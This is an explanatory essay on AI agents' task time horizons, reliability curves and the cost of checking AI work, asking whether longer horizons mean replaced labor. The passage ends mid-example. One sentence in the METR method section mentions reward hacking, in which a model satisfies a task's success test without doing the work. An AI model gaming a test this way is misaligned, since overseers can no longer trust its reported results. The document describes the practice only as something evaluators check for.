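# Why long AI task horizons may not mean replaced labor

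## What a task horizon measures and what replacing a worker requires

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can work as agents. Given a goal, a computer and some tools, an agent writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. Researchers measure this ability with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the working time a human expert needs, and the prediction comes from a statistical model. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes the best-known estimates.

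Those estimates have climbed quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most office tasks are shorter, taking an hour or an afternoon, yet most of the people who do them still have their jobs. The models also do worse in an office than their horizons suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. This is partly because of what the horizon measures and partly because of what an employer needs before replacing a worker.

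### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has an automated test for success. METR then hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where no reliable timing exists.

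The AI then attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the success test without doing the work. METR plots success against the logarithm of the time humans take and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

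A task horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that an AI can run unattended for eight hours. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a manager could split them among many workers. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

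A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon, so an employer can't hand over everything below that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. One of the original paper's main authors warned against treating the horizon as such a cutoff in a January 2026 piece for METR. Some tasks, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot, need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile.

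### How fast horizons have grown

The March 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in early 2026, it found a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November 2026, and Faisal gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

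Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The table gives METR's early-2026 estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cautioned against taking the central figure for that model literally.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
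| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% between the two suites, although the model had not changed. The intervals are wider for the strongest models because the suite had few tasks they could not do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a pre-release evaluation a month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

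That warning about 16 hours applies to the old suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, and models remained weaker on work that calls for judgment. The longer tasks extend the range of the measurement but improve its precision less, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. "About a working week" is therefore a rough figure, based largely on judgments of how long an expert would need.

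The growth looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. Cotra's record points towards faster progress. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, and her 80th percentile was around 40 hours, about a working week.

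However, equal proportional increases in task horizon do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent models have been improving in the harder range, so the easier range does not explain how fast they have improved.

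### Tasks, jobs and an accountant's month

METR measures AI performance on individual tasks, but an employer pays a worker to do a whole job. For example, an accountant who closes a company's books every month matches the bank statement against the ledger, chases department heads for missing receipts, decides how to record an unusual contract, writes a report on the month and explains it to the finance director. Each of these is a task, a unit of work with its own result, and her job is all the tasks she is paid to do.

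Automation means that a machine does a task with no human contribution, as when software matches the bank statement overnight. Augmentation means that a worker does the task with AI help and is still needed, as when a model drafts the monthly report and the worker corrects it. Labor replacement means that the employer produces the same output with fewer paid human hours because AI does the work.

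Automation can happen without replacing labor. If software saves the accountant thirty hours and she spends them on a cost analysis the company never had before, the employer has automated some tasks but still pays for the same number of hours. An employer can also replace labor while people still work on every task. If five accountants each save a fifth of their time with AI help, four of them can do the work of five, and the employer can cut a post.

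Her tasks are also complementary: doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. A clean ledger makes her decision about the unusual contract worth more, because the finance director can rely on the totals it feeds into. A bad decision about the contract would make the report wrong even if the matching were perfect. Cheap, accurate matching may therefore make her more valuable to the company, as long as it still needs her to make the decision about the contract.

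### From a long horizon to an automated job

The best models have a task horizon of about a week, and no single task in the accountant's month takes her that long. It follows that AI can do all her tasks and the company can do without her only if several other conditions hold. METR's tasks would have to resemble hers, and the models' success rate would have to be high enough for bookkeeping. Someone would have to be able to check the results without much effort. Each task would have to be doable separately from the others and without her knowledge of the company. The company would also have to reorganize its work around the software.

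Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised this problem in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), when the best models had horizons of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models could already write plausible ones faster than any person, yet people still wrote their own. Ho gave three reasons: horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, they shrink when the work must be more reliable, and real tasks come bundled with other tasks.

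The choice of tasks can change a horizon by orders of magnitude. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, then a colleague at Epoch, that applied the same reasoning to chess. It would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though they could not have run an office. METR explains why an 8-hour horizon on its own suite would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons elsewhere to vary widely. Its human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project, so an experienced employee would need less than eight hours for an eight-hour task. Most jobs also involve other people and have no success test that a computer can apply. All three limits apply to the accountant's month. A script can confirm that the bank statement matches,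 but not that the finance director understood the report.

Ho used the fitted curve to estimate how the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. A one-hour horizon at 50% fell to about 15 minutes at 80%, and extending the curve to 99% left less than a minute. The 99% figure is shaky because METR says it cannot measure horizons at that level with its present tasks. In a January 2026 clarification, METR said it would need around 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. METR's human testers also failed about half of the one-hour tasks, although Ho notes that many gave up from boredom or because their pay rewarded moving on.

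Even taken at face value, the reliability shortfall on its own may delay the automation of a task by only a few years. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon. If they do, closing a hundredfold gap would take between six and seven doublings, which is about two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and nearly four years if they double every seven months.

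It is less clear that the need to check the AI's work will go away with time. An employer who knew in advance which third of two-hour tasks GPT-5 would always get right could hand over those tasks and keep the rest. An employer who doesn't know needs someone to check them all. METR clarified in January that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

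Ho's point about bundling fits the accountant best. Ho went through emails from the previous year and asked what prevented the replies from being automated. An AI lacked information about whether Ho wanted the job on offer, what Ho's schedule looked like and what people had said in an earlier conversation about a project. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but giving it access to conversations would mean recording them routinely, which raises privacy and security problems. The accountant likewise knows which department head always files late and why last year's auditor objected to a certain kind of contract. Ho also argues by reductio that length is not the only obstacle. Any large task splits into one-second steps, so if length were the only obstacle, a machine that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. It could not, because each step depends on what came before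 it.

Slow adoption also plays a part, though Ho gave it less weight. In a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues that Ho cites, 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, and only 14% said they did not understand how to use them. Ho called this weak evidence and did not try to measure how much each obstacle matters. The essay shows that any one of the obstacles could account for the missing automation in 2025, but not that they will last.

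### The case that longer horizons remove the problem

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, looked at the same graph in March 2025 and expected AI to automate more work as its horizon grew. Todd agreed that most valuable work does not consist of well-defined, hour-long tasks, because people also have to work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and carry projects over days or weeks. Todd thought this was why AI with an hour's horizon automated so little. With a horizon of several weeks, AI could be a "digital worker", and a manager could give it a project and review the result, much as with a human employee. Larger projects would be split into pieces of a few weeks each, with a little oversight in between.

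This partly answers Ho's point about bundling. A company gives a new accountant the whole month-end close rather than ten-minute pieces of it, and the accountant learns who files late by chasing receipts. An agent that can carry out a whole project could pick up context the same way, so the employer would no longer need to split the job into separate tasks. Todd also pointed out that models had improved at similar rates on the messier tasks in METR's suite and when held to higher success rates. They were behind on both, by a couple of years for reliability, but were not falling further behind. Todd expected multi-week horizons at 50% reliability by late 2028. If a one-week horizon in November 2026 goes on doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches two weeks by March 2027.

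Todd also took seriously the possibility that progress could stall somewhere beyond hour-long tasks, because training by trial and error needs a clear signal of success and long, messy, high-context work rarely provides one. Todd thought it possible, too, that AI in 2030 would complete well-defined one-month tasks half the time but be unable to do messier work reliably. Significant automation would follow, but human leaders would still be a crucial bottleneck.

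There is little evidence on the digital worker itself, because METR's horizon suite doesn't test working with other people. Its January clarification notes that every task in the suite is self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. The author cannot say whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who needs none.

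## Probability models of success on long tasks

An AI's horizon shrinks when the work has to be more reliable, and how far it shrinks depends on how failures build up over a task. The simplest model treats a task as a chain of steps that must all go right. Per-step reliability (r) is the probability that the AI completes one step without an error that ruins the result. If every step has the same r and the steps are independent, the chance of completing an n-step task is r^n.

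Suppose an accountant's month-end close takes 100 steps, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets the whole close right is 0.99^100, or 37%, so it would get most closes wrong despite being almost perfect on each step. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%.

This model assumes that the agent never repairs an error, that every step is equally risky, and that the risk per step doesn't depend on the task's length. Real agents violate all of these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help them succeed.

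### From steps to hours

METR measures task length in human working time, so the model needs hours instead of steps. Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate: for each minute of the task, the chance of a fatal error is the same, given no such error so far. Success then halves with each added 50% horizon, much as a radioactive substance decays by half-lives. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon h,

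success = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. So splitting a two-day task into two one-day tasks doesn't let an agent complete it as reliably as a one-day task.

Solving for t gives a horizon of h × ln(p)/ln(0.5) at any success rate p. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, about a working week, the horizon is 13 hours at 80% success, 3 hours at 95% and 35 minutes at 99%.

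METR fits a logistic curve instead, which gives

horizon(p) = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the same 40-hour agent has an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. METR estimates β separately for each AI model, and it can be well below 1. In METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

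| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| 95% | 3 hours | 2 hours 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 1 minute |

The curves differ at high reliability because the failure rate falls at different speeds as tasks get shorter. Once failures are rare, making a task ten times shorter cuts the failure rate about tenfold under a constant hazard or a logistic curve with β = 1, but only about fourfold under a logistic curve with β = 0.6. With β = 0.6, the task therefore has to be far shorter before the agent reaches 99% success. The curves also differ on very long tasks. At 160 hours, four times the agent's 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives 6% success, while the logistic curve gives 20% with β = 1 and 30% with β = 0.6.

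### Which curve fits better

Ord drew the constant-hazard curve over METR's original results and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic, better for some AI models and worse for others. The constant-hazard curve also has only one number to estimate, while the logistic has two. Ord called for a formal comparison, and the result was evidence against a constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* after seeing a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve. This curve has a second number, k, and the hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6.

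In a Weibull model with k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 6 hours and a 99% horizon of 2 minutes. The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic fit does, and that the data aren't enough to determine which model is right.

In March 2026, METR published its own comparison. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted several curves to the rest and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, and the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did almost as well. The comparison did not include the constant-hazard model. Using a shared slope lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8, but raised its 80% horizon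 from about 70 minutes to about 95.

The slope is hard to estimate because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve treats success on such tasks as nearly certain, so a few odd failures flatten the whole curve. METR showed the size of this effect by refitting the Opus 4.6 data with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the refitted curve was steeper, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

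Other studies also find little difference between the curves where there are data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential and logistic decay on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves gave almost the same ranking of AI models and horizons of similar size. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of progress to METR's data and found that they gave similar results for the past but very different forecasts. The logistic curve does slightly better on METR's tasks, but that is no reason to trust its 99% horizon.

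### Why small gains in reliability matter

Errors compound over long tasks, so a small improvement in per-step reliability greatly increases the number of steps an agent can complete. At a 99% success rate per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising the rate to 99.5% doubles this to 138 steps, and raising it to 99.9% gives 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for stalled progress.

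Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested it on simple tasks. They gave language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Larger models correctly carried out many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. An employer who tried both on short assignments might see no difference between them.

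Under a constant hazard, each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon ten times shorter. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents need about one more year to reach the same horizon with an extra nine. This assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same rate, as METR expects. The Weibull estimates give some support for this, since k had changed little over several years of better models. Nearly all of the improvement came from a lower hazard at every point in the task.

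### Agents that repair their mistakes

An error ruins a task only if nobody fixes it in time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten. Its per-step reliability is then 99.9% rather than 99%, and its chance of completing the accountant's 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes only half its mistakes, the chance is 61%. An agent could therefore improve as much by learning to check its own work as by learning to make fewer mistakes.

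METR scores only the finished task, so its time horizons already account for errors that agents fix along the way. A forecast that multiplies single-step success rates leaves those fixes out. An agent that fails one step in a hundred in isolated tests may succeed more often than 0.99^n on a real project of n steps, because a failed calculation or an error message can alert it to the problem.

People seem to sustain their success on longer tasks better than AI does. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but Ord points out that they managed more than 20%. The Weibull estimates also show a difference between people and AI, with a k of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 for AI. One explanation is that people go back and correct failed parts of a task. Another is that the testers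 differed in ability. The ablest would account for most of the successes on long tasks, which would flatten the overall curve even if nobody corrected anything.

More direct evidence on how agents handle their mistakes comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), for which Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The error behind the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never removed the error.

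Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. It does suggest that the information needed for a repair was already available in many of these runs, so using it better could lengthen horizons considerably.

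### Failures concentrated in certain tasks

The formula r^n is also wrong if an agent is reliable at some tasks and almost always fails at others. METR's repeated runs suggest that this happens. If attempts are independent, the logistic curve predicts that a model's repeated runs at a task will all have the same result about 60% of the time. Fithian found that they did 83% of the time. An agent that has failed a task once will therefore probably fail it again, and an employer gains less from a second attempt than independent odds would suggest.

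Mixing easy and hard tasks also changes the shape of the success curve. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each kind of work, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours on familiar work and 10 hours on unfamiliar work. Given an equal mix of the two, it succeeds on 72% of 10-hour tasks. If its hazard were the same on all tasks, that rate would imply 26% success at 40 hours, but the agent actually succeeds on 41%, and nearly all of those successes are on familiar work. Someone who saw only the overall curve might conclude that the agent became less error-prone as a task went on, although its hazard never changed during a task.

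Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Ord had raised the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Tasks with rising hazards could also produce the same curve. The Weibull remains a usable description of how success varies with task length, but a k below 1 therefore doesn't show that the hazard rate falls during a task.

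Averaging over unlike cases can also produce numbers that describe no agent. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine AI models on four kinds of artificial task, reported a mean per-step reliability (r) of 0.61, and projected 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. Mittal probably calculated r^n for each pair of model and task, then averaged the results. If half the pairs had an r of 0.98 and the other half 0.24, the mean would be 0.61 and average success at 8 steps would be about 43%, but an employer would still need to know which half their work fell into.

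Mittal's underlying data support the formula only in part. Of three candidate curves, r^n fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task pairs. It fitted poorly on the most realistic task, in which an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 steps. A constant r would imply 76% at 16 steps, but the model succeeded in only 13%. A smaller Qwen model did better at 16 steps than at 4. All nine models are well behind the current best, so the results are weak evidence of how far today's agents can get.

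### Risk that changes during a run

The sudden drop at 16 steps could mean that errors become more likely as a run goes on. Mittal argues that they do, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. However, this average seems to include runs that had already gone wrong, while a hazard rate counts only runs with no fatal error so far. Once an agent gets one account balance wrong, the later balances that depend on it will be wrong too, so accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed the same.

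Sinha and colleagues found a way the risk could really rise. The models they tested made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason at length before answering reduced it.

Zhao separated the effect of a task's length from that of its content. Each task was a chain of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the last result by one listed number and added another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the task continued to 96 steps.

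The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of this effect in the first model and about half in the second. Per-step reliability therefore depends partly on n, and a figure measured on short tasks will be too high for long ones. Splitting the task is a partial remedy. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. A company could split a long project in the same way if it could verify the result at each break.

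Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may be quite different for the best agents. Zhao also looked for a rising hazard in METR's repeated runs. The results counted against a constant or falling hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, and for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way in the early-2026 data. But the test assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and that assumption failed in the arithmetic experiment. In the newer data, the finding also disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. It is still unclear whether the hazard rises or falls during a run for the best agents.

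### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

More data could settle which curve is right at high reliability, but it would take many more tasks than METR has. Thomas Kwa of METR called for about 300 tasks per band of task length, and METR's whole early-2026 suite, whose tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, has fewer than that. Even 300 tasks per band would not distinguish an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 97.5% of the time. The 99% agent would fail about three tasks, and three failures in 300 are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

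Running the same tasks more often adds little information, because repeated attempts usually end the same way. The tasks also have to be varied enough to include the problems that would make the agent fail in actual use.

Faulty tasks limit these estimates even more. If 2% of the tasks have a broken success test, a perfect agent scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. Kwa's estimate therefore also requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. The 99% figures in the table above could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because they come from curves fitted mostly to much lower success rates. This uncertainty matters most in work where an undetected error is expensive.

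### How far to trust the horizons themselves

The 50% horizon, from which all these calculations start, is also uncertain, partly because the human task times are imprecise. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the task's true length in 80% of cases, and that researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. In noisy data, the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR recorded. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR could not rule out no change or a 60% reduction. The choice of tasks matters as much, since leaving out the few public ones reduced the same model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

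Some corrections raise horizons instead of lowering them. METR ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to human time with a flexible curve, called a spline, that all the AI models share. The spline predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures. It mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and made almost no difference for the strongest models. However, the data include no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that point, which is where a horizon of a working week would fall. Human time also predicts AI success much less well on a broad range of paid tasks outside software.

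The growth rate of horizons is much more robust than their levels, as ErnestScribbler's November check showed. If systematic errors in the human times shift horizons by the full factor of 2.3, a measured 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. The twentyfold gap between the Weibull and logistic estimates at 99% equals about sixteen months of progress, if horizons at that level grow as fast as the 50% horizon.

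## The cost of checking and correcting AI work

How reliable an AI must be before delegation pays depends on what it costs to find and fix its failures. Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours at $100 an hour, so doing it by hand costs $1,000. For an employer who delegates the task to an AI,

expected cost = AI cost + checking cost + (chance of a caught failure × cost of repair) + (chance of an undetected failure × damage)

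Suppose the AI costs $50 and a person spends 1.5 hours checking its work, which costs another $150. If the checker catches every failure and redoes the 10-hour task from scratch, each failure adds $1,000. Delegation then saves money whenever the AI succeeds more than 20% of the time. At a 50% success rate, delegation costs $700 on average, but people still work an average of 6.5 hours instead of 10, with 1.5 hours spent on checking and 5 on redoing failures.

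If the checker misses one failure in five, and each missed failure causes $20,000 of damage, a failure costs $4,800 on average. Delegation then saves money only if the AI succeeds more than about 83% of the time.

| Success rate | All failures caught: cost | Human hours | One in five missed: cost | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 | 9.5 | $4,040 | 7.9 |
| 50% | $700 | 6.5 | $2,600 | 5.5 |
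| 83% | $367 | 3.2 | $1,000 | 2.8 |
| 95% | $250 | 2.0 | $440 | 1.9 |
| 99% | $210 | 1.6 | $248 | 1.6 |

An agent that succeeds half the time saves the first employer $300 a task but costs the second $1,600 a task. Profit is also a poor guide to how much labor the AI replaces. At a 25% success rate, the first employer saves $50 a task, though people still work 9 of the 10 hours. At an 80% success rate, the second employer could cut human work to about 3 hours but would lose $160 a task. Even if the AI always succeeded, a person checking everything would still work 1.5 hours a task.

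These figures leave out the cost of people's mistakes. If 2% of tasks done by hand also contained an undetected $20,000 error, the second employer's threshold would fall from 83% to about 77%.

### Why fewer failures may not mean less repair

The table also assumes that every repair takes 10 hours, however good the AI is. Thomas Kwa of METR warned that as failures become rarer, each may take longer to fix. If a better agent cuts a project's repairs from ten to five, but each takes two hours instead of one, people spend as long on repairs as before.

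This effect is limited on any one task, because a person can discard the AI's work and start again. If the AI fails at a 10-hour task, the person can't lose much more than the 10 hours needed to redo it plus the time spent trying to rescue the AI's work. However, employers will probably delegate longer tasks as horizons grow, and redoing a 40-hour task takes a week. Kwa therefore thinks that converting a time horizon into a labor saving requires records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work themselves.

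### What review does to a large speed advantage

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula to OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. On 220 tasks, experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and graders took 109 minutes to review an AI's version. OpenAI's GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its work to a human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed every result and redid the other 61%, the work went only 1.12 times as fast as it did without AI. Letting the model try repeatedly before a person took over raised this to 1.39 times. Using the older GPT-4o made the work slower overall.

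GPT-5 is no longer among the best models, so the 39% is out of date, but review time would still limit a better model. Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5's advantage could not exceed 3.6 times even if every result were acceptable, because review alone takes 27% as long as the original work.

The 1.12 figure probably overstates the work of repair. The most common rating for GPT-5's losing work was "acceptable but subpar", and an employer would not redo all of it from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect people to review faster as they get used to a task. But their formula leaves out the damage from undetected errors, and graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic.

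### How much checking is worth paying for

An employer can also choose how long to spend on checking. Lijo treats it as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. If the AI's failure rate is q and finding an error takes κ hours on average, the best checking time is

κ × ln(q/q†)

where q† is the failure rate below which checking isn't worth its cost. It equals the cost of κ hours of checking divided by the extra cost of an undetected error compared with a caught one.

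In the $20,000 example, a 1.5-hour check that catches four failures in five implies a κ of about 56 minutes and a q† of about 0.5%. At 83% success, checking for 3.3 hours instead would cut the employer's total cost from $1,000 to about $640. With checking time chosen this way, delegation would be profitable at any success rate above about 56%. But at 56% success, people would spend around 8.5 hours checking and redoing the work, which is most of the labor the AI could have saved.

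In Lijo's model, a better AI reduces the time spent on checking but not the number of errors that get through. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate saves about 2.1 hours in this example, while the rate of undetected errors stays at 0.5%. Once the AI itself fails less than 0.5% of the time, the employer should stop checking. To show with 95% confidence that the AI has reached that level, the employer would have to audit about 600 tasks in a row without finding a failure.

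People may search for errors less steadily than the model assumes, in which case the 2.1-hour saving is too high. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the cost of checking could rise as AI becomes more accurate. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves.

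The person who decides how much to check may also bear little of the damage from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In this model, a tiny difference in checking skill can change which option the worker chooses. AI makes workers who are good at catching errors more valuable to the employer. Others may rationally skip checks because checking takes effort and the employer bears most of the damage. Better tools could encourage checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

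### Chains of steps that share one check

An employer can also save on checking by letting the AI complete several steps before anyone looks at the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a run of steps a chain. The AI passes each result to the next step, and a person checks only the last one. If prompting and checking take a person t hours per attempt, and the AI succeeds at each step with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

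t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the person repeats the attempt until it succeeds. Adding a step to the chain adds no checking time per attempt, but it makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

The order of the steps therefore matters. A job might have ten steps, each taking 5 hours by hand or 1 hour of prompting and checking per AI attempt. The AI always succeeds at the five easy steps but only 10% of the time at the five hard ones, so a person does the hard ones by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, each easy step needs its own check, and the job takes 30 hours. If the easy steps come one after another, 1 hour of prompting and checking covers all five, and the job takes 26 hours. Exposure, the share of the job that AI could do or speed up, is the same in both cases. In the accountant's month, a decision about an unusual contract could come between matching the bank statement and drafting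 the report, so that each needs a separate check.

Chaining can also lead an employer to give the AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the AI gets the middle one of three steps right 90% of the time and always succeeds at the other two. A person could do the middle step in half an hour, which is less time than managing one AI attempt. But the first and last steps would then each need a separate hour of prompting and checking, for a total of 2.5 hours. Giving the AI all three steps as a single chain takes about 1.1 hours, so the employer does that instead.

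Small improvements in AI can therefore have sudden effects. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, restated here in dollars, a specialist earning $50 an hour spends one hour on a difficult step and another handing the work over. A second worker, earning $20 an hour, then spends four hours on an easier step, bringing the total cost to $180. The AI succeeds at the easier step with probability α and at the difficult one with probability α⁶.

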